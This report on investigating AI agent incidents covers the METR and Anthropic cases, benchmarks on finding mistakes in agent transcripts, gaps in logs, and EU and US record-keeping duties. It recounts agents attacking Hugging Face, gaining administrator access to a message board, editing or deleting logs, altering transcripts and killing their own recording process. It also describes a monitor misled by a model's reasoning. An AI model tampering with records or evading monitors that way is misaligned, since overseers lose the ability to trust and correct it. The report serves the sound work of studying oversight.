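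Investigators can only run such tests if they still have access to the model. METR couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but it meant METR could only study what the model had written and couldn't test how it would have behaved if the evidence had been different.

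The same explanations can also mislead AI readers. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's transcript, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When the monitor had only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing.

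So investigators, like the monitoring teams discussed earlier, would benefit from using two AI readers, one given the reasoning and one not. This doubles the reading, but publishing the wrong conclusion would be much worse.

Anthropic used AI graders for much of this analysis and couldn't check all of their output by hand. It trusts comparisons more than single percentages because a grader that is too strict will probably be too strict about both versions of a transcript, leaving the difference between them still informative. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that case. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

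### How often models find the mistake

AI-assisted reading is already common enough that dedicated software exists for it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes Docent, which researchers have used to find unsolvable problems in some tests, and Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with AISI. How much to trust such tools depends on how well models can find problems in long records.

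Rahman and colleagues measured this with runs from programming, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first step at which each run went wrong, judging it by what the agent knew at the time. The researchers then asked six leading models to find the same step. The best model found it in 27% of the failed programming runs and 32% of the failed computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

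*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The task was to find the earliest serious mistake that was still uncorrected at the end of the run. In one run, an agent planning a trip read a nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks found and fixed a different error in the budget but did not correct the hotel cost. In a typical run, another 48 steps followed the original mistake, so a reader who started at the end would have to work back through all of them to reach it.

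Most of their tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model chosen partly for comparing methods on equal terms. These are the results from both benchmarks:

| Who looked for the mistake | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Best of six leading models, programming runs | 27% |
| Best of six leading models, computer-use runs | 32% |
| DeepSeek, given the whole LongRCA record at once | 8% |
| DeepSeek, best existing method on LongRCA | 13% |
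| DeepSeek, the LongRCA researchers' own method | 24% |
| Two people reading the same LongRCA run | Agreed 40% of the time |

The last row shows that in 38% of comparisons, the two people chose steps more than 20 apart, so some of the models' low scores may be due to the question having no obvious answer. The researchers settled disagreements and threw out unclear cases before scoring the models. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, so the task isn't hopeless for people.

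The method that reached 24% divides the work in a way that is useful to investigators. The model first summarises each segment of the record to find suspicious steps. It then decides where the mistake began, based mainly on the original text of those steps and any instructions that one agent had given another. METR's investigators, by contrast, often had to rely on summaries.

Even with this method, a person who read five steps on either side of the model's answer would find the step where things started to go wrong only 37% of the time. An AI reader's answer is therefore better treated as a place to start reading.

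Newer models may do better, since Rahman and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the GPT-6 generation. A very small model they trained on their annotated runs found mistakes more accurately than the leading models did, so part of the problem seems to be a lack of training for this task.

Investigators also often need to answer an easier question, such as whether an agent attacked Hugging Face at all. The six models were better at judging whether a run had failed than at finding where it failed, but each either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones. Neither benchmark covers hundreds of agents working together or transcripts of millions of tokens.

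### Gaps in the record

An AI reader can only find what the recording system saved, and most of METR's transcripts were missing a little. Sometimes the container, the isolated environment in which an agent worked, was reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what these agents did after they found the board.

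Other transcripts ended too soon. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its author's transcript stopped. METR also found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. An early sweep for deception had missed these alterations.

An agent can damage a record without meaning to hide anything. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Many of the unsafe actions in that study happened late in long runs, when agents were clearing files or freeing resources to keep going.

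Kainan and Hershman's remedy was to keep the logs in storage the agent can't reach, and the OpenAI incident shows the benefit. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach from inside their containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR was reading, which a separate mechanism had recorded. Some agents had worked out that the logs they could reach weren't the ones that mattered.

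Protected storage solves only part of the problem, though:

| What can go wrong | Does protected storage prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits or deletes an old entry | Yes, if it can't get administrator access to the storage | Copies in a second place |
| The agent controls the machine that reports its actions, and the report is false | No, the storage will keep the false entry | A record made by another system, such as a network log |
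| The recording stops, or a reset discards part of it | No | Numbered entries, and an alert when a working agent goes silent |
| The agent's reasoning gives a misleading account | No | Comparing it with the actions, and rerunning the model |
| Nobody searches the record | No | A list of every run, checked against what the search covered |

The condition in the first row is important. The agents had gained administrator access to the message board's server by July 19, and OpenAI made METR's copy of the board on July 20. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the board much. But it couldn't check, because it had no transcripts from those last days.

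The second row shows why an investigator should want at least two records of the same event. An agent would have to falsify both consistently, and it may not know that both exist. METR matched messages to transcripts in this way, though its purpose was to find missing records.

For Anthropic's incidents, the most useful second record would have been a list of network connections kept outside the test environment. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The tests weren't supposed to have internet access, so a single connection to an outside address would have shown that something was wrong, whatever Claude believed, and a simple program could have flagged it in January.

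## Legal duties to keep logs and duties to read them

A law can require an organisation to keep a log without requiring anybody to read it. The European Union's AI Act, the first general law on AI, has much more specific rules on keeping logs than on reading them. Older rules for US hospitals, card payments and stockbrokers require a person or software to review the records.

### Four articles of the AI Act

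The Act divides its duties between providers, which put an AI system on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. The duties below apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Must anyone open a log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | No |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | No |
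| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | No |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, following the provider's instructions | Only if the instructions require it |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. Logs for all other high-risk systems can comply without showing that a person checked anything.

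The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that the people assigned to oversight can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it, and halt the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But nobody has to test whether they still catch mistakes, for example by planting errors. Biometric identification is again the exception, because two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That requirement doesn't apply to police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

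Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty to keep logs, which other laws, especially on data protection, can override. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out a matching duty for deployers.

The deployer's duty to monitor comes closest to a duty to read. If a provider's instructions call for an employer to check a sample of rejected job applications every week, the employer has to do it. If they only recommend watching for unusual results, a dashboard may be enough. Article 26 doesn't set an interval or minimum coverage, and it doesn't rule out leaving the scanning to software.

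The Act sets firmer duties for deployers once they discover a problem. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. It must also report any serious incident immediately. But a deployer that never reads its logs is less likely to find reason to suspect a risk. The Act therefore gives someone the authority to act, which is part of human review, without clearly requiring them to read the logs first.

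### Whether a coding or office agent is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main uses, including recruitment, managing workers, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The products include medical devices, toys and lifts. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the lowest of the Act's four risk tiers.

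The agent that limits orders for an online shop is almost certainly not high-risk. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that agents aren't a separate legal category, so the high-risk duties apply only to an agent that meets the ordinary test. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Kainan and Hershman point out that the duties also don't automatically extend to a tool that helps build a high-risk product. If the same developer used the agent to write recruitment software, the software could be high-risk while the coding sessions remained outside these rules.

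An office agent can become high-risk when its use changes. Suppose a personnel department asks a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. If this changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including automatic logging and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

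The original provider may also be responsible from the start. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Many office agents are sold as able to do nearly anything, so this could cover a lot of them.

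Splitting the work between agents might not avoid high-risk classification either. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), an agent that feeds information to a decision-making system would be classified together with it. An agent that only summarises CVs could therefore be part of a high-risk recruitment system. However, the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

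None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. It left Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged, but added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines. These could clarify how closely a deployer has to look.

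Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their providers must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months could easily lose the exemption.

The high-risk duties would probably not have covered the agents on OpenAI's message board, because hacking tests aren't among the listed uses. The Act's separate risk-management rules for the most capable general-purpose models do take account of how models behave as agents, but they don't require anyone to read each transcript.

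### No set format for an agent's log

A company that wants to comply also has to decide what an agent's log should contain. Kainan and Hershman reviewed the AI Act and several other texts and found that none defines a format for an agent session. They stress that keeping a log doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is running.

Two of the texts are voluntary standards. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a verification standard for AI with two relevant requirements:

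- Requirement 12.1.1 is to log AI interactions with the context of the session and technical data specific to AI.
- Requirement 12.4.2 is to record security-critical actions that the AI initiates, including who approved them, when, with what settings and with what outcome.

The second is more useful to a reviewer because it names the approver. But a person who clicks "approve" without reading would produce the same entry as one who spent ten minutes on the decision. The other standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a documented AI policy and whatever operational controls the organisation selects, but it doesn't specify an agent session log. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to document the components of their software, but it doesn't specify an agent session log either.

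*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that typical logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. A complete transcript of the applicant-ranking agent might show every CV it read but not whether a recruiter ever looked at the people it rejected.

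*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording a named reviewer, what they can decide, what should make them intervene, and where they should escalate a problem. These details were missing or unclear when people at OpenAI noticed the message board in May.

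Kainan and Hershman's proposed format only partly fills the gap. Every signed record must name an accountable owner, but it must name a reviewer only when a developer works alongside the agent. In their example of this, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A team that wanted an independent check would have to add a rule that the owner and reviewer be different people.

### Three fields where someone has to look

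Three older sets of US and industry rules go further. The health rule, 45 CFR 164.308, binds hospitals, health insurers and many of their contractors. The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, reaches shops and payment companies mainly through their contracts. Rule 3110 comes from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. As of 2025, they compared like this:

| | Health data | Payment cards | Brokers' communications |
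|---|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports | Security events and logs from systems that handle card data, among others | Business letters, emails and internal messages |
| Who reviews | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | A registered principal, meaning a qualified supervisor, who can delegate the work but stays responsible |
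| How often | "Regularly" | At least daily for the most important systems | The firm decides, based on risk |
| Is sampling allowed? | The rule doesn't specify | Not for logs on the daily list | Yes, if the firm's approach is reasonable |
| Is automation allowed? | The rule doesn't specify | Required | Yes, for example to screen for keywords |
| How long records last | Six years for required documentation, no set period for raw logs | 12 months | Generally three years |

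The US health department proposed stricter security rules in January 2025, partly because the existing ones leave so much to each organisation.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft discharge letters. A record of which patient files the agent opened would probably count as system activity, so the hospital would have to include it in its reviews. Hospitals already use such records to look for staff who open a patient's file without a reason, and software could compare the files the agent opened with the letters it had to write. That comparison wouldn't reveal a wrong dose in a letter. The hospital's reviews could also miss an error in the agent's memory file, because a note about a patient isn't obviously a record of system activity.

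The payment-card standard would cover part of the order-limiting job if the shop's order system handles card data. Software would check that system's logs every day. The developer's laptop and the agent's transcript and memory file might be outside the standard's scope. But if the agent copied real card numbers into its transcript, the laptop would be storing card data, and dealing with that would be more urgent than reviewing logs.

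Daily automated checks suit simple signs of trouble, such as the first stray file in OpenAI's package store. The standard also requires organisations to address the anomalies they find, so closing an alert unread isn't enough. But this rule helps only if it is clear what counts as addressing an anomaly, since OpenAI's responders did investigate the June alert.

These checks are also much easier to run on a login from an unusual country than on a sentence in a memory file, such as the invented requirement about internet addresses.

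FINRA's rule is the closest match for the notes and messages that agents write, because it already deals with ordinary language. It requires a record of which message was reviewed, who reviewed it, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Just opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. The rule is stricter than code review at many companies, where an approval without a comment may be the only evidence that anybody read the code.

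If a brokerage's agents sent 10,000 messages a day, a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each message could read a random 1% in about 50 minutes. A single improper message would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, which is why firms also use keyword screening. Keyword screening is less dependable with agents, since they can invent their own shorthand. It is also unclear whether messages between agents, or an agent's chain of thought, would count as internal communications.

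A company could combine the useful parts of these rules without waiting for a law. Software would check each day's agent activity, and a named person would review anything it flagged, along with a sample of memory changes and messages. The company would record what that person read and decided, so an auditor could see whether the review had happened. The review would still depend on the person paying attention.

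### The cost of keeping everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything quickly becomes impractical. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They think the bank couldn't reasonably afford to retain and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call.

For text, storage alone looks cheap. In the earlier estimate, the agents of one heavy user, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote 2.8 million tokens a day and took in about 15 million new ones. At four bytes a token, that is about 71 megabytes a day, or 13 gigabytes over six months. Storing those 13 gigabytes would cost about 26 cents a month, assuming cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month. If the harness saved the whole conversation again at every step, the six-month total would be about 1.5 terabytes, which would cost about $30 a month to store. Even that is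 small compared with the $2,400 a day it cost to run the agents.

Scanning costs more. Passing those 18 million tokens once through GPT-6 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's October prices, would cost about $45 a day, excluding the monitor's output. That is 2% of the agents' bill. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots would need far more storage, because images take up much more space than text. But for most coding agents, the largest expense is probably a person's time.

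Retention periods could cause more trouble than storage bills. A deployer that used Claude Code for high-risk work would have to extend the tool's 30-day default or collect the transcripts elsewhere. Even the legal minimum of six months may be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, and by then a company that kept only the minimum could have deleted the evidence.

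### Privacy and scattered records

Keeping transcripts longer also means keeping more personal data. The bank's transcripts would include clients' identity documents and credit histories, and a developer's might include passwords or a complaint about a manager. The transcripts also show when employees worked, what they asked for help with, and how often they had to correct the agent. A manager who opened them to check the agent could also use them to judge the employee.

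The AI Act only partly addresses the privacy problems of keeping and reading logs. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but a general notice may not identify who will read the workers' transcripts.

Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide from the start what they log, who can see it and how long they keep it. They also recommend against logging every reasoning step. Article 12 seems to allow this, because it requires a record of relevant events, not of every word. But the discarded reasoning might later have explained why an agent did something. A company could instead keep full transcripts briefly, let few people open them, and keep a shorter record of tools, approvals and changed files for longer.

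Kainan and Hershman's signed records would make this easier, since they remain after the company deletes the transcript. They can include the name of the model, the tools it used and the person responsible. A record might also contain a digital fingerprint of the transcript, which an investigator could use to confirm that a surviving copy was genuine, but not to reconstruct a deleted one.

Even a company that keeps everything it has may not have the whole record. The records of the order-limiting job, for example, are split between the developer's laptop, the AI company, a code-hosting service and perhaps a cloud provider. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that these companies often don't share this data. The AI Act's retention duties cover only the logs under each organisation's control, so even if every company complied, there might be nobody who could follow the job from start to finish.

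METR avoided most of this problem because OpenAI held both the message board and the transcripts. If a different company had held each, METR would have needed both companies to cooperate to match a message to the agent that sent it. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. That would make records easier to combine, but each company would still have to agree to hand them over.

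Contracts could settle some of this in advance. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model and tool suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agreement could cover the supplier's logs, how long the supplier keeps them, and how quickly the supplier must produce them after an incident. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models aren't. A company whose agents depend on a free tool may therefore have to record the tool's activity itself.
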